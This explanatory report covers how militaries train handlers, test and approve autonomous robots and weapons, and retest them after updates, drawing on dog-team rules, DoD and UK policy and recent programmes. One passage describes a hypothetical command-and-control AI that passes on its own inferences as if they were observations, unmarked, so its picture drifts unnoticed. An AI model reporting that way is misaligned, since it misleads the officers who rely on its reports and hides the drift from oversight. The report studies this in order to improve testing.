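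Wood concludes that soldiers should start building this familiarity while engineers are still training the system. Handlers would learn what data the engineers use, watch the system make mistakes, see how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break the system themselves. A handler who had looked through the resupply robot's training images, for example, might have noticed that almost nobody in them was crouching. In the field, handlers would decide when the system was safe to use and answer for the results. Afterwards they would stay with it through diagnosis and repair, and have a say in any retraining.

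The argument is weakest where it moves from familiarity to accurate prediction. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but the owners may be wrong. He concedes in a footnote that owners don't always predict their pets' behaviour well, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge.

Testers can check a handler's intuition. Suppose the resupply robot makes 20 deliveries at night in dust and five of them fail. Before each delivery, the handler watches the robot for a minute and writes down whether anything seems wrong. If the handler flags six deliveries and four of those fail, the handler has probably noticed something real, because six random flags would include four or more of the failures only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

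In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based only on predictability from a deeper trust based on understanding a partner's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust is enough for a truck, but soldiers need thick trust in one another because training can't cover every situation they will meet. Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon adapts too much to its surroundings for thin trust to be enough, and that current training and procurement give soldiers no way to develop thick trust in it.

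The slides suggest three remedies, which forces could combine: a specialised handler like those who work with animals, training with the full unit at boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and a new process for developing and buying weapons so that everyone understands them. Training the full unit also makes sense for the resupply robot, because the soldiers who unload it stand closer to its wheels than the handler does.

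Wood asks for less than Roff and Danks do, since he wants handlers to predict when the system will go wrong but not to fully explain why. That is more realistic for a machine that may have no beliefs or values to understand. Roff and Danks were also writing about machines that select and attack targets and make their own plans. A resupply robot working within its tested conditions is much closer to a truck, so its handler can rely mostly on the performance map. The handler's judgement matters most in conditions the map doesn't cover.

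### What dog teams do

Wood says you can't simply buy a trained dog and fully expect it to listen to you, but the US Air Force does something fairly close. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022), a specialist squadron trains the dogs and supplies them to units, which pair them with handlers who have passed a separate course. The military dog precedent therefore supports practising and qualifying as a pair more strongly than having the handler present from the start.

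Much of the Air Force's system could carry over to robots:

| Rule for dog teams | Possible equivalent for the resupply robot |
|---|---|
| A new pair has 90 days to meet the standard | Handler and robot qualify together before delivering to a platoon |
| Detection tests cover each available odour, in at least three kinds of place | Tests cover each row of the performance map that the handler will use |
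| The handler keeps daily records, which the kennel master signs each month | The handler logs interventions and surprises, and a supervisor reviews them |
| A detection pair practises every certified odour within 30 days or loses its certification | The handler practises each known failure mode on a fixed schedule |
| The kennel master or a trainer retests detection every 180 days | An instructor who doesn't work with the pair retests it |
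| Detection pairs recertify every year and after a change of handler | The handler requalifies every year and after a change of robot or software |
| The handler attends all veterinary appointments | The handler attends repairs and fault diagnosis |

The U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 190–12* (2007), an older set of rules for dogs, also treats initial certification, recertification and validation as separate steps.

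The Air Force qualifies its working dogs for particular tasks. If a dog fails a critical task in controlled aggression, the squadron commander must issue a written order against releasing it to use force, but the dog can keep searching for explosives. A robot and its handler could likewise lose their qualification for night deliveries and keep working by day.

The Air Force also keeps practice scores separate from test scores. An explosives-detection dog must score 95 per cent in certification but only 50 per cent on each odour in monthly training, so its handler can attempt difficult searches without risking the pair's certificate. Robot handlers need the same freedom, or they will practise on easy tracks to protect their scores.

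The tests can be small, with a minimum of two trials per odour and one search with nothing hidden. A dog trained on all nine authorised explosives could therefore pass by finding 18 samples out of 18, which would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its detection rate is at least about 85 per cent. The daily records are valuable partly because they add months of evidence.

Handlers can also distort a test if they think they know the answer. Intagliata's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts* describes a study in which dogs gave more false alarms when their handlers believed that drugs or explosives were present. Guidance from Britain's NPSA, a government security authority, explains why trainers should test detection dogs double blind, with nobody beside the dog knowing where the samples are. The test team should likewise hide the schedule of staged faults from the resupply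 robot's handler and anyone nearby, even though the robot won't pick up cues from the handler's posture.

Changing handlers can greatly affect a dog's performance. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine scent dogs with the woman who had trained them for three months and with a stranger who had read notes on each dog and practised for about half an hour. The dogs found significantly more targets with their trainer, and three didn't work for the stranger at all. Those three still scored between 98 and 100 per cent for ignoring the wrong samples, because a dog that never signals gives no false alarms.

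The dogs weren't professionals, and because the study had only one person in each role, it can't fully separate familiarity from other differences between the two women. The dogs were also more distracted with the stranger, so part of the drop came from their reaction to her. A robot's software normally behaves the same way whoever holds the tablet. A new robot handler has to requalify because of gaps in their own knowledge, and may need less time than a new dog team.

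### Where machines differ from dogs

A fault in one robot may exist in every robot that runs the same software. If two bomb-detection dogs each miss one bomb in 20, independently of each other, both will miss the same bomb about once in 400. Two identical robots with the same miss rate could both miss it nearly once in 20. Wood raises this problem and replies that networked systems need much closer ties to their handlers' actions than dogs do. Closer ties would help a handler stop one robot, but they wouldn't warn the handlers of the others. The force also needs a way to pass on one handler's report and someone with the authority to halt the whole fleet.

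Software updates can make a handler's experience misleading. A dog is recognisably the same after remedial training, but an update can change how a robot brakes without changing how it looks. Wood wants handlers to take part in repairs and in decisions about retraining, which would at least ensure that they know about the change. They would still need to watch the new version drive, in addition to the retests that the update requires.

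A handler can't spend months with every robot in a large fleet. The Air Force normally gives each handler one dog and never more than two, whereas one operator in Colonel Bell's brigade controlled five drones. But if 100 robots run the same software, most of what a handler learns from one applies to the rest, apart from individual quirks such as worn brakes. Standard warnings would also help. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes common signals for what robots can and can't do, as consistent as traffic signals, so that people don't have to start again with each machine.

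Soldiers can also become too fond of a robot. Wood cites a 2009 news report in which a bomb-disposal soldier with tears in his eyes brought in a damaged robot and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, which is the kind of danger that forces buy robots to keep soldiers out of.

Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading that software into any available vehicle, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner. This might work, but handlers may still become attached to a particular machine, like the soldier in the repair shop who wanted that same robot mended. Wood expects balancing bonding and detachment to remain a training problem. An exercise could provide some evidence if the opposing force disabled the robot in the open and observers recorded whether anyone broke cover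 to fetch it.

### Whether seeing failures helps

Familiarity can also make handlers overconfident. Wood expects people who know a system well to know its limits, but he only sketches his proposal and reports no trial of it. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) describes trust within the armed forces as significantly under-researched, so most of the useful evidence comes from civilian volunteers.

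Some of that evidence counts against relying on experience alone. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, particularly if it doesn't explain its behaviour. That is also a reason to value explanations more than Wood does. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, lists familiarity with a technology as one factor that influences automation bias.

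Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey came closer to testing Wood's idea in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated alarm and fault-diagnosis system. During training, some participants experienced the system missing faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses later relied less blindly on the alarms and overlooked fewer problems. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and were just as likely to act on a wrong one.

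The study was small, but it suggests that seeing one type of failure may not prepare people for another. A handler who has watched the resupply robot miss a crouching dummy may still accept a false report that the track is blocked. Training therefore has to include examples of each important type of failure.

Failures can also put people off a system that works well. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90 per cent of users were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63 per cent after two. Before giving up on a robot, handlers should know that even a good one will sometimes fail twice in a row. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of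 the time has a nearly one-in-four chance of doing so at least once in 30 deliveries.

Later successes can restore people's confidence in a robot even if nobody has fixed the fault. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. The robot's perceived reliability recovered after viewers saw it succeed. Watching a video involves people much less than directing a robot does, but the result suggests that a month of successful deliveries could make handlers less cautious about a failure they saw in training.

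Telling people how well they are doing may not keep their trust in an automated aid accurate. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback, but their trust didn't follow changes in the aid's reliability. Handlers may need to see the robot's results as well as their own, separated by test condition.

None of these experiments tests whether joining a robot's training makes someone a better handler. A force could test this by having 20 soldiers join the robot's training while another 20 take an ordinary operator course of the same length. Each soldier would then face one staged fault that neither group had seen. If 16 of the first group and nine of the second caught it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time. The team would also have to count needless interventions,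 in case the first group had just become more nervous.

Soldiers who have spent months with the developers are no longer typical users, so an operational test that used only them could make the robot look easier to handle than later units will find it. The test should also include handlers who have had only the course the force plans to give everyone.

### A training sequence built from the performance map

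Operator courses already cover some of what handlers need. *Robotic readiness* (Gourley, 2024) describes how soldiers prepared for that year's Robotic Combat Vehicle trial in California. They drove for miles using automated convoy and remote control, practised in urban areas and over long-range networks, and were due to complete crew evaluations and gunnery. The Army also spoke of training the robots' software through simulation and real missions, but the article doesn't mention soldiers taking part in that work.

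A handler course can add sessions in which soldiers meet the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised, which *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* calls "capability onboarding". The paper recommends showing people what a robot can do to reduce undertrust, and the conditions in which it may fail to reduce overtrust. For the resupply robot, the sequence might go like this:

1. **Reliable conditions.** Handlers follow the robot by day in clear air. Before each run they write down how likely they think it is to succeed.
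2. **Known weak conditions.** They move to night and dust, with dummies in place of people, and make the same predictions. After a failure, an engineer uses the log to show them whether the camera missed the dummy or the planner ignored it.
3. **Rare failures.** The team stages the failures that handlers are unlikely to see by chance, such as a crouching dummy, a frozen camera picture or a delayed order.
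4. **Attempts to trick it.** Handlers try to defeat the robot themselves, and testers follow up any trick that works.
5. **Decisions under load.** Handlers run ordinary missions with their usual radio work and few staged faults. They decide when to send the robot alone, when to watch it and when to use a truck.
6. **Qualification.** An instructor tests each handler on named tasks and conditions, using faults the handler hasn't seen before.

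The third step is necessary because handlers learn little about rare events from ordinary experience. If the robot fails to stop for a crouching soldier six times in 10,000 deliveries, a handler who accompanies it on 200 deliveries has about an 11 per cent chance of seeing this happen.

By the fifth step, handlers should be able to turn the map into decisions:

| Condition | Result on the map | What the handler should do |
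|---|---|---|
| Day, clear air | 30 of 30 deliveries succeeded | Send the robot alone on the tested track |
| Night, dust | 15 of 20 succeeded | Use a truck for essential supplies |
| Night, dust, person crouching on the track | Failed to stop in 6 of 20 trials | Keep the robot back until the track is clear of people |
| Day, dust | No repeat runs | Treat the robot as unproven, however well it does in clear air |

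The hardest thing to teach handlers may be that the robot's test results don't cover conditions in which it wasn't tested. A handler who has seen 30 successful runs in clear air will be tempted to assume that a little dust makes no difference.

The qualification test should include plenty of cases where the handler should send the robot. Otherwise a handler who never sends it would score well, as the dogs that never signalled did. To match the robot's pass mark, a handler would have to get 22 varied cases right in a row. A simulator could present that many in an afternoon, and a few live runs could show whether the handler behaves the same way outdoors.

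A handler's certificate should list the conditions and software version it covers. Handlers also need regular refresher training, including an occasional staged failure after a long run of successes. If a platoon uses the robot through a dry, clear summer and dust storms begin in September, its handlers should repeat the night sessions in August.

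## Deciding whether to field the system, and with what limits

A qualified handler can judge whether to send the resupply robot out on a particular night, but somebody more senior must first decide whether platoons should have it at all. The test team reports its findings but doesn't make that decision. In a large American programme, an official called the milestone decision authority does, weighing the report against cost, schedule and the needs of the force.

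Accepting the remaining risk is a separate step, governed by Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go up to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition chief. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Because a risk's ranking determines who must accept it, a programme office in a hurry has a reason to rank risks low. Whoever accepts a risk should ask how the team arrived at its ranking.

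### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for each claim, and an argument that the evidence applies to real use. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 calls for an assurance case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Similarly, under the US Department of Defense's manual for operational tests, testers must define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for how the system performs across that whole space.

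It is easy to present the evidence and skip the argument. The robot made its 30 clean deliveries by day in clear air on one track. To claim that it will do as well for a platoon somewhere else, the team has to explain why the two places are alike in the ways that matter. Part of the robot's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why it should apply to the platoon | What could undermine it |
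|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers reliably by day in clear air | 30 of 30 deliveries succeeded | The platoon's track is also gravel, with a similar slope | All 30 runs used the same track |
| It stops for people in its way | Staged encounters with a dummy | The dummy wore the platoon's uniform | The team staged crouching dummies only at night in dust |
| The safety monitor brakes if the driving software doesn't | Trials with false distances and frozen software | The platoon's robot has the same brakes and top speed | The monitor and the driving software may share a camera |
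| Handlers know when to keep the robot back | Qualification tests with unfamiliar faults | The platoon's handlers will take the same course | The tests used rested soldiers |
| The platoon's robot is the one that passed | Records of parts and software | The order forbids changes without a retest | The manufacturer can update the software remotely |

The last column shows what a decision-maker should ask for next. In the second row, for example, nobody knows how the robot responds to a crouching soldier by day. The team could stage 20 such encounters in a day or two. If the robot stopped every time, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least about 86 per cent reliable, which may still be too low when a failure could mean hitting a person.

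The last row matters more for learned software than for an ordinary machine. The Department of Defense warns that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. An approval should therefore name a specific trained model, not just the training method.

An assurance case can also fail because the people writing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. People could easily make the same assumption about a robot that soldiers have liked through a year of exercises. One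 protection is to give the logs to someone outside the programme and ask them to show that the robot is dangerous.

### From the performance map to an order

The decision is rarely a plain yes or no, because the robot does well in some rows of the map and badly in others. For each row, the decision-maker has roughly five choices:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the resupply robot |
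|---|---|---|
| Approve | The robot met the pass mark and the team has checked the main hazards | The handler may send it alone on gravel by day in clear air |
| Require supervision | A person has the time and information to prevent the failure | The handler watches while it passes a known roadblock at walking pace |
| Bar | The robot failed, or nobody has tested it | No deliveries at night in dust, and none in snow |
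| Redesign | The mission needs the condition and engineers know what to fix | New lights and camera software for dust at night |
| Reject | The robot can't do its main job, or it takes more work than it saves | The platoon gets nearly all its supplies at night in dust |

When a failure in testing worries decision-makers, requiring supervision helps only if the supervisor can act in time. The handler whose robot steered towards a crate had 1.75 seconds. The evidence for a supervised row should come from trials in which a supervisor faced that failure, with the radio delay and other duties the job normally brings.

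A tired sergeant also has to be able to check the limits in the dark, and "not in poor visibility" is too open to interpretation. In the boundary tests, the robot began to stop too close to people at night when visibility fell to between 60 and 70 metres. Once the team has filled in the map's blank row for clear nights, the order could allow night deliveries only when the handler can see a marker post 120 metres away. The margin allows for dust that thickens during the trip and for a heavier load than the one tested.

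Sometimes changing a limit makes a barred condition usable. At 4 metres per second, the safety monitor has to start braking 7.5 metres from a person. At 2 metres per second, the same formula gives 4 metres. The three-kilometre trip would take 25 minutes instead of 12.5, still well inside the 45-minute limit. The team would have to test the robot at the new speed before anyone relied on it, because with less momentum it might get stuck on a sandy slope that it used to cross.

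The order should also name someone who can relax its limits. If a platoon runs out of water during a dust storm at night, sending a robot that succeeded in 15 of 20 trials may be better than sending a truck crew under fire. A company commander could accept that risk, provided everyone keeps off the track. Without a named person, soldiers will probably either break the limits quietly or follow them when they shouldn't. An expiry date is also useful, because someone then has to look at the newer evidence.

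Such limits are binding for weapons. The Department of Defense requires its senior commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and approved and how their operators were trained.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

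Before fielding the weapon, the officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, that operators understand the limits of its autonomy, that lawyers have finished their review, and that a plan is in place for monitoring it in service. The directive ties the standard of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could do but sets no success rate, so each programme has to propose and defend its own pass mark. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, so a weapon that avoids mistakes by never firing wouldn't satisfy it.

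Whether a machine needs these reviews depends on its intended use. The unarmed resupply robot doesn't need them. If the platoon mounts a machine gun on it and a soldier selects every target, the robot becomes a semi-autonomous weapon, which must go through testing but not the senior review. If software selects the targets, the robot generally needs both approvals.

Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming missiles and other materiel targets are exempt from the senior review. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriot killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The review takes place long before a battle, so it would not slow the response to an incoming missile, and the 2003 deaths suggest that these weapons need it as much as others do.

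The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the review and approvals but not the directive's separate section on testing, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever acquisition route the programme takes.

Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of how soldiers are ordered to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but its operator makes the final decision to strike. Testers of such a weapon need to know what prevents it from attacking without that decision. If the only safeguard is a menu setting, they should check whether a tired operator, a lost radio link or an update can change it.

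The commentary also questions the phrase "specific target group," which describes what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. An operator might send a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. A test team could settle this for its own weapon by staging the dispersal and stating in the order what the drones must do.

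#### What the test manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual for operational tests covers unarmed systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to the resupply robot. However, it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI (which produces new text, images or plans) and other advanced types of AI.

Systems excluded from the manual still need testing. The manual does not cover fighter aircraft software that learned by trial and error in a simulator, but the directive still requires realistic tests if the aircraft is armed. The officials reviewing the programme should ask who checked its test methods. The manual also would not cover a language model that turned "wait by the wall" into a route for the resupply robot.

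#### Which rules are in force

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI that President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a yearly review of it. There was no clear public sign of a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest one that testers can readily consult. It may no longer apply in full, because the Department could have changed its rules without announcing it. A programme preparing for review should check the current rules with the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives the requests.

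The memorandum itself doesn't relax any test requirement. It calls for testing of AI systems across national security agencies, and it defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A map that covers only the intended conditions can't establish robustness, so the team would also need results from its deliberate search for failures. The White House ordered officials to draw up standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, though some of the methods may be classified.

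Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This affects the last row of the assurance case, because if the manufacturer could update the resupply robot without approval, the platoon might end up using a version that nobody had tested.

### How the British rules differ

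The British Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI, *JSP 936*, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout defence, including AI unrelated to weapons. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need more senior approval.

The American directive classifies a machine first by whether it is a weapon and then by whether it selects its own targets. The British rules are based on the use of AI and the risk it brings. They would therefore cover the resupply robot's camera software, which uses AI and could cause the robot to run someone over. The American directive does not cover that software because the robot is unarmed. A robot that followed only hand-written rules would fall under Britain's ordinary safety regulations instead.

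The British approach depends heavily on assessing risk honestly, because a low rating makes approval easier. The American categories leave less room for dispute, but they can require three senior officials to review a harmless weapon while requiring no such review for a dangerous truck. A test team does similar work under either approach, because neither sets a passing score.

### Two programmes and what decided them

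#### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army tested the Robotic Combat Vehicle with soldiers from 2019 to 2024, then halted the programme in spring 2025 as part of a broad reorganisation. Army leaders objected mainly to the cost, because a very cheap drone could destroy a vehicle priced at around $3 million.

The experiments had revealed serious problems, including short radio range and the need for a third control vehicle to run four robots, but the Army had treated these as things to fix and carried on. The decision appears to have rested mainly on cost and the spread of attack drones, and only slightly on test results.

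Tests could have examined the Army's objection to the vehicle's cost. Suppose an attack drone costs $1,000 and the enemy needs 50 of them to stop one vehicle. The enemy would then spend $50,000 to destroy $3 million worth of equipment, so the objection would still hold even if the vehicle proved hard to hit. But this comparison leaves out what the vehicle achieves before it is lost. A robot that draws fire away from a platoon might be worth the price, and the published accounts of the experiments don't compare units with and without robots. The Army therefore had good evidence of the vehicle's cost but much weaker evidence of its value.

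#### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force wants uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly alongside its piloted fighters. In 2023, before any CCA had flown, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000 CCA, assuming two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. He also wanted each one to cost no more than about a third as much as an F-35, so that the service could afford to lose some.

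In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft and dropped Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman from that round. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew 16 months later, so its flight results can't have influenced the choice. The dogfights in the X-62A may have encouraged the Air Force by showing that software could fly a fighter, but they provided little evidence about which company's design was better.

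The flight tests had a clearer effect on details such as software and schedule. After the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, its flights stopped for about six weeks while engineers corrected the autopilot, but the programme continued.

The Air Force planned its production decision for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, little more than a year after the first flight. That is long enough to learn whether an aircraft flies safely and obeys a pilot's orders, but a short time to measure how often it completes a mission against an enemy who jams its radio and learns its habits. Judging a production decision on this schedule requires knowing which tasks the Air Force had tested by then and how many of the flights used the software that squadrons will receive. The senior review may not raise these questions, because the directive classes the aircraft as semi-autonomous if a human pilot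 selects each target, as the Air Force has said one will.

### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow approval also leads to casualties. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Department buys innovative technology. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the June memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed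 of adoption.

Hegseth has gone furthest with counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed on 28 September, in which he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy.

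Interim approvals fit well with a performance map, because officials can approve the system for the conditions where the evidence is good. The memo also tells officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, which saves time if the conditions match. But a test in which a gun turret hit drones from a parked truck in clear weather isn't evidence that it can hit them from a moving truck in rain, so the second user still needs to compare the two maps.

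#### When waiting is worth it

Delaying a system can lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Suppose, as a rough example, that trucks make 360 deliveries to a platoon in three months, and the enemy wounds or kills one soldier for every 300 deliveries, or 1.2 in total. A good resupply robot would injure somebody once in 1,000 deliveries, or about 0.4 times in those three months, and a bad one once in 100, or 3.6 times. Three more months of testing would therefore lead to about 0.8 more casualties if the robot is good and prevent 2.4 if it is bad. The testing is worthwhile if the chance that the robot is bad is more than about one in four, assuming that the tests can distinguish a good robot from a bad one.

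The answer changes if the force gives the robot to one platoon and goes back to trucks after the first accident. The bad robot would then add only about 0.6 casualties, and waiting would make sense only if the robot was more likely to be bad than good. This is a good reason to start small. If every platoon received the robot in the same week, one shared fault could injure several people before anyone halted the fleet.

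Forces can often field the robot in some conditions while they keep testing it in others. The platoon could use it on clear days now while the team continues testing it at night. Testers could also gather evidence faster. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has proposed adapting range-safety rules to machines without crews, which would let testers attempt more runs, and riskier ones, in the same number of weeks. Cutting the number of independent reviewers, by contrast, only reduces how much of that evidence they can check.

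#### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

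The services' own test agencies run most trials. The office approves test plans for major programmes and others it chooses to oversee, and reports the results to Congress. The Department of Defense also relies on it to set standards for testing autonomous weapons and to judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Cutting the office will get robots to soldiers sooner only if its reviews were delaying them. Supporters of the cut could strengthen their case by publishing how many weeks those reviews added to each programme.

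Some historical evidence suggests that such tests can stop a bad purchase. In 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after tests showed that it added too little to the weapons the Army already had. By then the Army had spent about $1.8 billion and received around 50 of the guns. The case supports testing realistically and doing so earlier.

Independent reporting also matters. Outsiders learned about many of the 2025 drone failures from journalists with leaked summaries and unnamed sources. A company that wants a contract has reasons to call a crash an isolated event, and so does a programme office that wants its budget. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could face the same pressure. The Pentagon plans to establish it by October 2027 and is seeking "acquisition and service-like authorities" for it, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon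 Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the command both buys robots and campaigns for their use, someone outside it should judge whether they work.

#### The Coons–Reed bill

Reed and another Democratic senator, Chris Coons, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in June. It would turn much of the 2023 directive into law but require fewer approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify a system before prototyping and again before fielding, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs the second time. Each verification would last three years. Systems that were not reviewed under the old rules would generally need verification.

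The bill would also make the test director responsible for ensuring that every covered system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. This would include systems the office doesn't currently oversee and AI capabilities that aren't weapons. The change would add a lot of work for an office that has just lost half its staff, and without more money the director might have to rely mostly on the programmes' own documents.

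The U.S. Senate bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, even if they aren't defending a base or a crewed vehicle, as the directive requires. The exempt weapons also fall outside the policy that triggers the test director's new duty, whereas the directive lets them skip the senior review but still requires testing. Other laws and the directive would continue to require tests of a weapon like Patriot, but the bill wouldn't strengthen those requirements.

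Another exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary could use one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifying Congress, unless a defence committee objected within 30 days. To support that finding, testers would have to run both weapons on the same tasks in the same conditions, rather than compare separate reports from different test ranges and seasons.

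In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added language largely based on the bill to its draft of the annual defence policy act. The draft also provides for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. This could help testers, who now learn about other programmes' accidents largely from the press. Negotiators were still working on the final act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, so these provisions were not yet law. If the final act omits them, Reed may get another chance to pass them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and he is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

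## Testing again after software changes and combat use

The order allowing the resupply robot to drive alone by day in clear air is based on 30 deliveries, all made with one version of its software on one gravel track. Even if the team ran those trials perfectly, the results predict the robot's performance less well as the robot, the ground and the enemy change.

### Why test results age

New software is the most obvious reason to test again. Retraining the camera software to recognise one kind of object can also change how it responds to others. New sensors have a similar effect. For example, a camera mounted 20 centimetres higher records a crouching soldier from a different angle. The ground also changes, as when a month of heavy truck traffic turns firm gravel into ruts.

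Enemies deliberately adapt, which can make a system less effective even when the system itself hasn't changed. In 2024 Russian forces began using drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't stop. A jammer that had defeated every radio-controlled drone in its trials became much less useful. The Department of Defense manual for operational tests requires the test strategy to list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate in service because of new sensors, new data or new threats.

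An autonomous system's behavior can change without a software update. The Department of Defense distinguishes offline learning, in which developers freeze a model after training it, from online learning, in which the model keeps learning during use. A robot that learns online may behave differently in July than it did in June, even with the same software version. A robot with a frozen model can also behave differently as the information it stores changes. For example, if the resupply robot records on Monday that a parked truck is blocking the track, it may still take a detour over an exposed ridge on Thursday, even though the truck left on Tuesday.

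Militaries mostly treat a test result as valid until somebody declares a change to the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. An AI system tracks ships and aircraft for a naval task group, and each watch officer takes over its picture from the previous one. The system passes on its own inferences along with real observations, without marking which is which. Its behaviour drifts as the inferences accumulate, but nothing prompts a retest because no one has changed the software.

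### Deciding which tests to repeat

Few forces could afford to repeat every trial after every update. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to check that software still works after a change, and the team has to choose which tests to rerun. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Identify everything that changed, including training data, settings and parts.
2. Trace the change through the robot to find the tasks it could affect.
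3. Rerun a fixed set of past failures.
4. Test a random sample of everything else.
5. Restore the earlier version if performance falls below a limit that the team set beforehand.

The manufacturer's release note is a poor guide to what changed in an update, because "improved night vision" might cover both a retrained model and a new braking setting. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to state how often developers retrain each model and to track versions of the models and their data. Testers can also compare the new files with the approved ones and ask about every difference.

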